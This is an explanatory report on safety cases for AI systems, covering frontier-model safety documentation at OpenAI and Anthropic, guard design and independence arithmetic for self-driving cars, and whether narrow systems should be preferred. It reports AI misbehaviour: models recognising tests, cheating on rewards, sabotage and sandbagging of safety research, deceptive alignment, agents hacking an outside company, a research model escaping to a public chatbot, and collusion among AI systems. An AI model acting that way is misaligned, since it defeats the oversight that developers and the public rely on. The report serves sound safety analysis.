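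OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines say that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking a model that does so too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for cheating, which monitors can catch more easily when the model states its intention. Finding few signs of recognition is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely recognises tests, unless the developer can also show that the model usually writes down what it has noticed.

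The other remedy is to make tests more like real use, as the European Union did when it began measuring car emissions on ordinary roads. Developers can build tests from records of actual work, using the same tools and tasks of the same length. This is harder for dangerous tasks than for harmless ones, because developers cannot, for example, let a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it would.

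### What developers have published

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what their developers want. Under the policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

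Anthropic gave two main reasons: it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. The report then examined specific ways the model could contribute to a disaster, such as planting hidden flaws in software or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

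The report combines an argument that the model would not misbehave with an argument that it could not succeed if it tried, which is stronger than relying on either alone. But both arguments depend partly on tests that the model might recognise as tests, so they could fail together, just as spray can obscure both cameras in a lane-keeping system. The report's estimate of "very low" risk is also hard to compare with a numerical limit such as 10⁻⁷ a year. The report covers sabotage by the model but not misuse by people. It came out five months after Claude Opus 4, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

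*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on limited internal use of a model designed to work on long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. In safety-case terms, the incidents were defeaters for any claim that the tests covered realistic behaviour. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in actual use. This result is encouraging because it connects test scores to behaviour outside the tests, but it applies to failures OpenAI had already seen, and the next long-running model may fail in some other way.

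### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Until 2026, most discussion of frontier safety cases was about whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for "structured safety documentation" earlier, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

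The proposal came after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer to gather evidence from smaller ones, Help Net Security reports. It also expanded its monitoring of how models used software tools, which added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

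The September guidelines list practices that a safety case for a training run should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models for completing tasks by cheating, and should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own containment. They should also keep unalterable records of the model's actions and monitor training closely enough to stop a run before it causes harm. These practices address real failures, but they are more a checklist than an argument. A safety case would also have to explain why a model whose developer follows them is unlikely to cause serious harm.

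That will be hard to establish before a run, because the model the case covers does not exist yet. The developer has to reason from smaller runs and earlier versions, which may lack the capabilities that make the finished model dangerous. A practical answer is to divide the run into stages and require new evidence before each one. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it refers to "continuing" a run.

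The guidelines cover RL training but not later use, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to outside customers, and that these requirements were slowing its releases. It had already halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident in which a research model reached a public chatbot, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the September proposals would be enough but thought they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether OpenAI has done so unless they can read the completed safety cases.

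### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that safety cases for frontier models are worth writing but that most attempts leave out what makes the method useful. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification works only if researchers adopt those industries' methods as well as the term "safety case".

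Their main complaint is that most frontier safety cases start with a finished model, which developers argue is safe to release because tests have found no serious problem. Engineers also test aircraft engines, for example against bird strikes, but those tests are one step in an argument that begins with the design. A similar case for an AI model would explain which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data and why it chose a particular training method. It would also cover monitoring after release and continue until the developer withdrew the model.

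Feakins and colleagues also object to how researchers choose hazards. If only catastrophes count, it is unclear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. They ask whether it counts only if it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. The lane-keeper's engineers avoid this problem because they count every unintended lane departure as a hazard, even if it hurts nobody.

Some safety case arguments are also incomplete. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. None of the frontier work that Feakins and colleagues surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

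Under one proposal, developers would begin with a risk assessment and build the safety case from it. The developer would list the hazards, eliminate those it can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the others. It would record all of this in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In the proposal's example, a model has learned about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all such material. The developer instead trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules. Training on ratings can make a model flatter its users, so the risk owner must decide whether to accept that side effect.

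One sample safety case, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, has the top goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. The evidence comes from published research and does not concern any particular model, so the example shows how to lay out a case but does not test whether a developer could complete one.

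The criticism about timing is convincing. The research model that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training, so a safety case written for its release would have come too late. The criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who used deployment as their main example but said safety cases could also inform decisions about whether to begin training.

The methods that Feakins and colleagues want to transfer would need more adaptation than they describe. They compare AI companies' capability levels with carmakers' integrity levels, and want industry standards for the hazards behind them. But a carmaker sets an integrity level for one hazardous event in a known vehicle. An AI company's capability level mostly reflects what the model can do, because exposure and controllability depend on uses that nobody has specified.

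Deciding how much risk is acceptable is even harder. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI, but note that the severity of a possible human extinction would appear to be infinite. If so, no precaution would ever be too expensive, and developers could not use the principle to decide when to stop adding precautions.

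Some AI safety researchers reject safety cases for a different reason. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, wants companies to publish risk reports instead. He worries that writing a case for safety makes people reason worse, a concern close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Whether developers write safety cases or risk reports, requiring them to state the strongest evidence against their own conclusion would help.

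### One structure for narrow and general systems

Hospitals and carmakers need a way to combine evidence about a general model with evidence about the product that contains it. Habli and colleagues propose one, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the two proposals are not independent support for each other.

The BIG argument starts with ethics, including who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. The next level is an argument about the whole system, both within its operating context and outside it. The lowest level covers the AI model, with one module for purpose-built models and another for general-purpose models. Writers can link the two modules when a purpose-built model is based on a general-purpose one.

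For the pharmacists' assistant, the system argument would cover the login, the permissions and what pharmacists do with the answers. The purpose-specific module would cover how the assistant finds and uses Irish product information. The general-purpose module would cover dangerous capabilities. Its writer would have to define "unacceptable outcome" and argue, for each capability, either that it cannot lead to such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

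Habli and colleagues show what connecting the levels can achieve, using the example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can seriously harm a patient. The original program recommended such a change in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%), compared with 60 (3%) for clinicians treating the same patients. After the engineers changed the training to penalise large changes in dose, the program's number fell to 170 (8%). They could do this because they knew the drug, the patients and the hazard before they trained the program, which the developer of a general-purpose model seldom does.

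The structure therefore shows which evidence is missing, but the assistant's supplier would still need the developer's test results, and perhaps details of the training data, to complete the general-purpose module. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for frontier models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. Their structure still suits a product such as the assistant better than a safety case that covers only catastrophes.

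### Reusable templates

Writing each safety case from scratch would be slow, and reviewers would find the results hard to compare. Lee and colleagues have proposed templates that developers can fill in and combine. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, and provide patterns for four recurrent problems: finding capabilities through testing, judging risk when there is no correct answer to compare against, updating a system after deployment, and deciding whether a risk falls below a threshold. They apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders.

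The pattern for comparative risk would suit the pharmacists' assistant. Its supplier may be unable to say how many wrong answers are acceptable, but could argue that the assistant makes no more mistakes than pharmacists who use reference books. The comparison needs plenty of data. If pharmacists make 12 serious errors in 1,000 questions and the assistant makes 9, chance could easily account for the difference. It also needs a sound baseline, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human and automated systems developers use for comparison never received formal certification. Comparing totals would also hide any errors that a pharmacist would never make, such as inventing a product leaflet.

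The assistant's supplier may rely on another company's model, which that company can change without notice. The supplier would then have a safety case for a model it no longer uses. The pattern for updates addresses this problem, which the lane-keeper's maker seldom has. The supplier can use a template as a reminder to repeat its tests after each change, but it also needs a contract that requires the model's developer to announce changes or keep the old version available.

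Templates could also make weak safety cases look more complete than they are, as the long checklists for automated vehicles sometimes do. They should help most with the parts that recur, such as the steps for checking an update, but someone who knows the hospital still has to list the hazards.

### The two cases side by side

The table compares the illustrative lane-keeper with a typical frontier model. The second column combines the sketch by Buhl and colleagues with current practice, mainly at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks from its released models, and sometimes from internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI has also called for international standards that define good evidence and set baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The lack of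 such standards explains much of the difference in the rows on acceptance level and review.

| | Lane-keeper | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of claim | One software version on motorways, within stated limits on speed, rain and light | One model under stated conditions of access, with open-ended uses; usually catastrophic risks only |
| Hazard list | Derived from the driving task, with a separate claim that the list is complete | A few severe outcomes, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; no agreed way to show that the list is complete |
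| Acceptance level | One injury from lane departures in 100 million hours, divided among the components | Usually a capability threshold or a verbal judgement; Buhl and colleagues suggest a yearly probability as an illustration |
| Kind of evidence | Failure rates, track tests, sampled motorway driving and records from use | Capability tests, attacks on safeguards, behaviour tests that the model may recognise, and monitoring |
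| Independence of review | An approval authority that can refuse, though the maker can choose which country to apply in | Mostly the developer's own committees and board, sometimes with outside testers or reviewers |
| What triggers revision | A change to the software or the ODD, or a safety indicator that exceeds its limit | Further training, better tools, wider access, a new kind of failure, or the end of the period that the case covers |

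## General-purpose models confined to narrow tasks

Some products fit neither column of that table. The pharmacists' assistant runs on a general-purpose model but does one job, and several companies now take large models that began with general training and use them only to drive cars. Whoever writes the safety case for such a product has to decide how far to rely on the model.

### Trusting the model or guarding it

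Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, built-in restrictions and testing. Under the "dependability" perspective, they assume the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler parts that limit the harm, so the safety case depends mainly on those parts. Engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way.

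Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers can supplement tests of conventional software with a detailed understanding of how it works, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. Correcting each failure as it appears may not help much either. In an example from Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, while another has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers would have found nearly all of the 100 faults but only about 1% of the 100,000, so fixing those would barely change the second system's failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to have many rare faults, though they base this on judgement and not measurement.

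They also argue that language models lack a proper model of the world, although they concede that implicit ones may emerge from training. The first claim becomes harder to defend as language models improve, but the argument for guards doesn't depend on it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, later proposed that the ratio of conventional engineering to AI is "a strong determinant" of how to assure a system. A self-driving car has plenty of conventional engineering that can check the AI, but a chatbot with a few added instructions has very little, so the chatbot's makers tend to concentrate on making the model itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is a mistake and want external checks for chatbots too.

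The ratio is only a rough guide, and it is more useful to ask whether something other than AI can detect the hazard and prevent the harm. An AI pilot could control every movement of a drone while a conventional navigation system kept the drone inside permitted airspace. A car might use AI only to perceive the road, yet no conventional component could check most of what the AI perceived.

### The arithmetic of a guard

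A guard checks or limits another component's output before it takes effect. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its guard misses one such error in 1,000. If the guard's misses are independent of what caused the error, the combined rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 hours.

Now suppose a tenth of the model's errors arise in conditions that also defeat the guard, such as glare that blinds a camera they share. The rate becomes

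1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000 hours,

which is about a hundred times worse. Making the guard ten times better at catching the other errors would hardly change this figure. Reducing the shared errors from 10% to 1% would improve it to about one in 91,000 hours.

Independence is also very hard to demonstrate. The illustrative lane-keeper's detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its guard may miss no more than 1.9 of these errors in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would have to see the guard catch about 1,600 errors without a miss. That would take about 16 million hours, as long as testing the detector and guard together. Testers could produce errors faster by choosing difficult conditions, but they would then have to show that these errors resemble those that occur on the road.

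Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence, but not the strong confidence that a low failure rate requires. The best guard is one that engineers can justify from its design, without first measuring how often it fails.

### Layers, diversity and micro-ODDs

A simple guard for a car might combine radar with emergency braking. It would only need to detect that something was in the way, not identify it. In the Tempe crash, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never established her path. A guard that treated any object ahead as an obstacle might have braked in time.

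The same guard might also brake hard for an empty cardboard box, which is dangerous in traffic. To make such interventions rare, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system, while the limitation system reduces how often the plant needs it. In a car, the main AI might identify the cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A more cautious AI layer could treat it as an unknown object and change lanes early enough to avoid emergency braking.

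The cautious layer is more useful if it has its own sensors or separately trained software, an approach engineers call diversity. If it relies on the main system's representation of the road, it cannot protect a pedestrian that system missed. Diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but engineers struggle to show how much diversity helps in a particular case because some scenes are difficult for every design.

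Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own conventionally engineered backup guard. A guard using radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway guard could use cameras with conventional software to look farther ahead and reduce speed earlier. Another component would recognise the current micro-ODD and select its guard, so it would need strong assurance too.

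The illustrative lane-keeper shows why the choice of guard matters. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h but 93 m from 110 km/h. The car may still be travelling at 110 km/h as it approaches the end of a stationary queue. If the selector classified this as dense traffic and chose a short-range guard, the guard would brake too late. Selecting the guard by the car's own speed would avoid that mistake and not require AI.

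### What a guard can check

A guard needs a rule it can test and a safe response for when the output breaks it. The next table compares four kinds of output.

| Output | Rule a guard could enforce | What could still go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | No wheel crosses the lane marking | The sensors misread the marking | Steer back or slow down |
| Speed | The car can stop before the nearest object ahead | The sensors miss the object | Brake |
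| Code | The program meets a written specification | The specification is wrong or incomplete | Reject the code |
| Medical advice | The dose is below the listed maximum | The drug is wrong, or a warning is missing | Withhold the answer, which may delay treatment |

The speed rule is a short calculation. At 110 km/h, with half a second's delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs

30.6 × 0.5 + 30.6²/(2 × 5) ≈ 109 m.

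A guard can repeat this calculation many times a second, and engineers can review every line of its code, but they still have to show that the distance it receives is correct. The lane rule has the same weakness, because a guard that relies on the main detector's lane markings will reproduce any error in them.

Code is easier to check than advice. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional tools can often verify code, plans and schedules, however an AI system produced them. The tool can return an error report, and the model can try again until its output passes. But someone has to specify what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Large programs have many more requirements, and their users may not have thought of them all.

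For the pharmacists' assistant, a guard could compare each dose with the maximum in the product information. It would flag a dose of 50 milligrams if the maximum was 50 micrograms, but not a missing warning about another illness. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a lay person could verify an explanation from an "AI doctor". A pharmacist could do so more easily, but might check less once the answers were usually right, as a driver might when supervising a good automated system.

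The supplier might add a second language model to review the answers. If both models were trained on similar text, they might both confuse the two medicines called Flomax, and the calculation with shared errors would apply. Restrictions trained into the original model are even less independent because they rely on the same internal workings that produce the answers. They may still prevent many bad answers, but the supplier cannot treat them as a separate layer in the safety case.

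Confining the model removes some hazards. The assistant's job doesn't require instructions for making chemical weapons, so the supplier can block requests for them altogether. Because the job is stated, the supplier can also work out what harm a wrong answer could do and how reliable the assistant needs to be.

### Waymo's foundation model

Driving should suit this approach because engineers can write rules about distance, speed and lane position. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" behind the company's taxis. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) quickly enough for immediate driving decisions. Another part is a vision-language model, which processes images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then adapted it to driving. If a vehicle is burning beside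 a clear lane, the vision-language model can signal that the taxi should turn round or take another route.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. Changing Gemini would therefore not by itself alter the taxis already on the road.

A separate validation layer in the car checks each path the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as a "hard backstop" that tests the path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the paper also calls the layer "AI-based", and the foundation model produces some of the signals used for validation. These descriptions don't establish that the layer has its own perception. If it doesn't, it could approve a path through a pedestrian the main system missed.

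The foundation model also underlies Waymo's simulator and its "Critic", which searches driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo (2026) describes the newest simulator as a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But a weakness in the foundation model could affect the driving software, the simulated tests and the Critic at once. Outside evidence, such as the recordings from school buses in Austin, is a more independent check.

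Waymo's main public evidence is its crash record, which covers the complete service, including maps, sensors and remote workers. It therefore cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that "pure end-to-end systems", in which one network does all the driving, could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gave no failure rates for the comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, given its long head start.

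### NVIDIA's model and its fallback

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software to carmakers. Its Alpamayo-R1 model takes images from several cameras, writes an explanation of a driving decision and plots the car's path for about the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that, in simulations, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that only plotted paths and had 25% fewer close encounters.

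These improvements are relative to another model, so they don't show that the failure rate is low. If the simpler version had left the road once every 100 hours, a 35% reduction would lengthen the interval to only 154 hours. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets and measured a response time of 99 milliseconds. Those tests show that it runs fast enough to drive, but a safety case would also need its failure rate.

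NVIDIA had to train the model to make its written explanations and actions agree, and reports a 37% improvement in their consistency. If the two can disagree, a guard that checks only the explanation could approve a dangerous path, so it would need to check the path itself.

NVIDIA pairs the end-to-end model with a separate perception and planning system, which it calls "safety-certified". In NVIDIA's diagram, the car follows either a validated plan from the model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, which is closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend than Waymo's AI-based layer is. NVIDIA would still need to show that the fallback perceives the road accurately and rarely fails in the same conditions as the model.

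The evidence for this is limited. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses this paired design, was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and features such as emergency braking and lane-keeping support, so the award provides little evidence of how the end-to-end model drives through a city. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has assessed the plans for managing the safety of NVIDIA's Level 4 system, which is different from measuring how safely it drives.

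Topan, Anand and colleagues acknowledge how much evidence is necessary in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. They put the overall requirement at no more than one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours. An illustrative target for collisions at junctions is one failure in 20,000 hours, which would take about 60,000 hours of error-free driving to demonstrate. They propose using simulation to extend the evidence and replaying real drives to measure how far the simulator differs from the road. The plan is sensible, but NVIDIA's partners would still have to produce a convincing record for each vehicle.

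### Wayve and Tesla

The London company Wayve uses a single large network to turn sensor data into motion. The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026) reports that the system does not depend on traditional high-definition maps or hand-coded rules. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said it was not enough to add data and hope errors would disappear. He wants a design that supports a "robust behavioral safety case".

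For now, human safety drivers are the visible check on Wayve's driving system. Wayve and Uber launched a London taxi service on 3 September 2026 with trained safety drivers and authorisation for 15 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. An operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration. Eastern Eye's *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* describes another takeover, after the doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. Wayve said it was confident that its system would have handled the situation.

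The ride cannot settle that question because the driver intervened. Wayve could replay the event in simulation, but a few reported rides provide almost no information about a failure rate. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) reports that Wayve has also worked with researchers on an ODD-based framework for testing driving datasets. The framework could support the data stage of an AMLAS safety argument, but a good dataset does not guarantee that the system will drive well.

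Wayve's technology is also due to appear in consumer cars with supervised, hands-off driving from 2027, according to its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Ordinary owners would then supervise the model instead of trained safety drivers, so the London record would not transfer directly even if the software were identical.

Axios reports that Tesla is developing an end-to-end system that relies on cameras alone. The Autopilot investigations showed that drivers often fail to catch errors made by Tesla's driver assistance, but the investigations don't provide a failure rate for the end-to-end system. Comparing Tesla with Waymo would require Tesla's driverless mileage and crashes for each type of road.

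Using only cameras also makes independence harder, because it rules out a radar-based guard, which can work through heavy rain and fog. Adding sensors does not always solve the problem. The car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar but combined their results badly.

### Assurance or only the label

Engineers can test whether confinement has worked by assuming that the model produces its worst possible output and asking what would prevent harm. If the pharmacists' assistant tries to change a prescription, it fails because it lacks access. If it gives plausible but wrong advice, only the pharmacist can catch the error before it reaches the patient. Confinement therefore provides the assurance of a narrow system for the assistant's actions but not for its advice.

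The published car designs do not yet provide that assurance. NVIDIA's fallback could provide it if NVIDIA's partners showed that the fallback perceives hazards well enough when the model fails. Wayve still relies on safety drivers, and describing its network as a taxi driver does not make it more reliable. Tesla's network would need a check that works without an attentive driver before confining the network to driving could provide much assurance.

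Despite the uncertainty about its validation layer, Waymo has strong evidence of a low injury rate because its cars have driven enough miles for outsiders to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo could not have used that record to justify its first driverless trip, and a new company cannot use it as evidence for its own cars. The pharmacists' supplier has no comparable measure of exposure. It would have to record how many questions of each kind the assistant answers and have pharmacists check a random sample, including answers nobody had complained about.

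## Whether narrow systems should be preferred

A hospital could avoid the difficulty of confining a general-purpose model by buying a program that only compares each prescription with a list of known drug interactions. That program would never invent a product leaflet, but it couldn't answer most of the questions pharmacists ask. The choice depends on what the hospital wants to limit, and people who argue for limited AI differ on what to limit.

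### Breadth, autonomy and capability

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, autonomy is how much it does without human approval, and capability is how well it does its tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) similarly treats an AI agent's generality as a separate dimension from its autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

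| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction checker | One task | None; a human acts on each alert | Modest |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | One game | Chooses its own moves, but only on the board | Superhuman |
| Motorway lane-keeper | One task | High within its ODD | Adequate on easy roads |
| Pharmacists' assistant | Many kinds of question about medicines | Low; it cannot prescribe | High, but uneven |
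| General-purpose agent that operates software | Open-ended | High | High |

In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for limits based on how AI systems combine autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems that are only autonomous, only general or only highly capable. He thinks systems with two of these properties would need major efforts to manage, and he would not build systems that have all three to a high degree. He wants "Tool AI" instead, which includes narrow systems but also general ones that only answer questions. If a tool has some autonomy, he wants an estimate of the probability that it exceeds its limits and a justification for that estimate, as in a safety case. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide the justification, though so far it works only for simple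 properties of fairly short programs.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI with broad knowledge but no autonomy. They argue that humans could lose control of an AI system only if it combined intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and could only estimate how probable an answer is. It would know about every field, so it is not narrow in the sense used here.

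An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text by people who were lying or pursuing their own goals. The training data for Scientist AI would record that someone made a claim, and the system would estimate whether the claim was true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would encourage that pattern.

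The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the researchers have no finished algorithm for labelling the claims. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, so autonomy depends on the whole product. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

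### Hazards that people can list and test

The best reason to prefer a narrow system is that its makers have to define its task before they can build it. Relins and Birks (2026) explain this in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing. Developers who train a program to match faces need labelled examples of correct matches, which also let them calculate how often the program is wrong, overall and for each ethnic group. A police force that wants a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements only has to write a prompt, and nobody needs to decide what a correct summary is. A summary can get every fact right but still mislead through what it leaves out.

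Khlaaf argues that a general model's risk is intractable to assess without a specified use. Relins and Birks add that general-purpose models remove the practical pressure to specify a use, so safety work becomes optional.

A narrow system can be easy to test and still perform badly. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a sepsis-prediction model that Epic, a medical-records software company, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Its narrow task neither made it reliable nor led to adequate outside testing before hospitals adopted it. But the researchers could establish the failure by comparing alerts with diagnoses. If the model had written free-text assessments, experts would have had to read a sample and would have disagreed about some of them.

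The hospital could also define a task for a general-purpose model and test it on that task. Relins and Birks would still call the product general-purpose, because they apply that label to any product that uses such a model at any step. By that rule, Waymo's taxis might count as general-purpose, since Waymo used Gemini to train part of the foundation model behind them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, gives self-driving cars as its example of narrow systems. Waymo has much better evidence of safety than most narrow products, so what a product contains is a poor guide to how well it has been tested.

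Relins and Birks are right to distrust the label "narrow", though. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a society that restricts general AI, where companies secretly use it in services they present as narrow. The scenario is fictional, but any rule that favours narrow products gives sellers a reason to call their products narrow.

Relins and Birks also propose a rule of "technological parsimony". An organisation should choose a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, it should document why it needs a general-purpose model. The rule is sensible for a hospital too, and would favour using the interaction checker to check interactions.

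### Who answers for a mistake

A narrow tool usually produces a limited output, such as a risk score, and a human decides what to do with it, so it is fairly easy to tell what each contributed to a bad decision. A general-purpose model may write the whole analysis. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer can find an error in such an analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out, in which case the model has saved no work.

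This argument goes too far, because checking an answer often takes less time than finding it. A pharmacist might need ten minutes to find the right dose in a long document but only a few seconds to confirm it on the page the assistant cites. The argument is much stronger for omissions, since no citation leads the pharmacist to a warning that the assistant left out. A hospital can reasonably make pharmacists responsible for checking cited doses, but to make them responsible for every omission, it would have to give them time to do the research again.

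Assigning responsibility also does little good if the responsible person cannot prevent the harm, as crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a narrow system, showed. Narrowness makes it easier to establish who contributed what to the harm, but the maker may still give the human a role that people can't perform.

### Whether a failure stays in one domain

A fault in a narrow system is limited to that system's task, so a faulty lane-keeping system cannot cause a prescribing error. A fault in a general-purpose model could affect every organisation that uses it. If 100 organisations use unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of serious failure in a year, an average of one fails each year, and the chance that all fail together is practically zero. If all 100 instead use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables every user, the average is still one failure a year, but the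 failures happen all at once. This matters because a hospital whose system fails can send patients to neighbouring hospitals only if their systems still work.

However, this protection comes from independence, which narrow products may lack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The software had a narrow job, but all these industries depended on it.

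Narrow systems can also cause harm together even when each is doing its own job. On 6 May 2010, a trading program began selling 75,000 futures contracts at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. American regulators found that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within minutes.

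A safety case for one of those programs would have missed the danger unless it covered how the others would respond. Even pairs of systems soon become numerous, since 20 systems form

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

Drexler (2019) gives a partial answer in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes replacing a single general agent with "comprehensive AI services", many services that engineers can test separately and use to check one another. Drexler argues that AI systems would collude most easily if they were few, similar, and repeatedly interacting and sharing information, while many different systems with opposing tasks would find it much harder. Copies of a single general-purpose model are closer to the arrangement that makes collusion easy.

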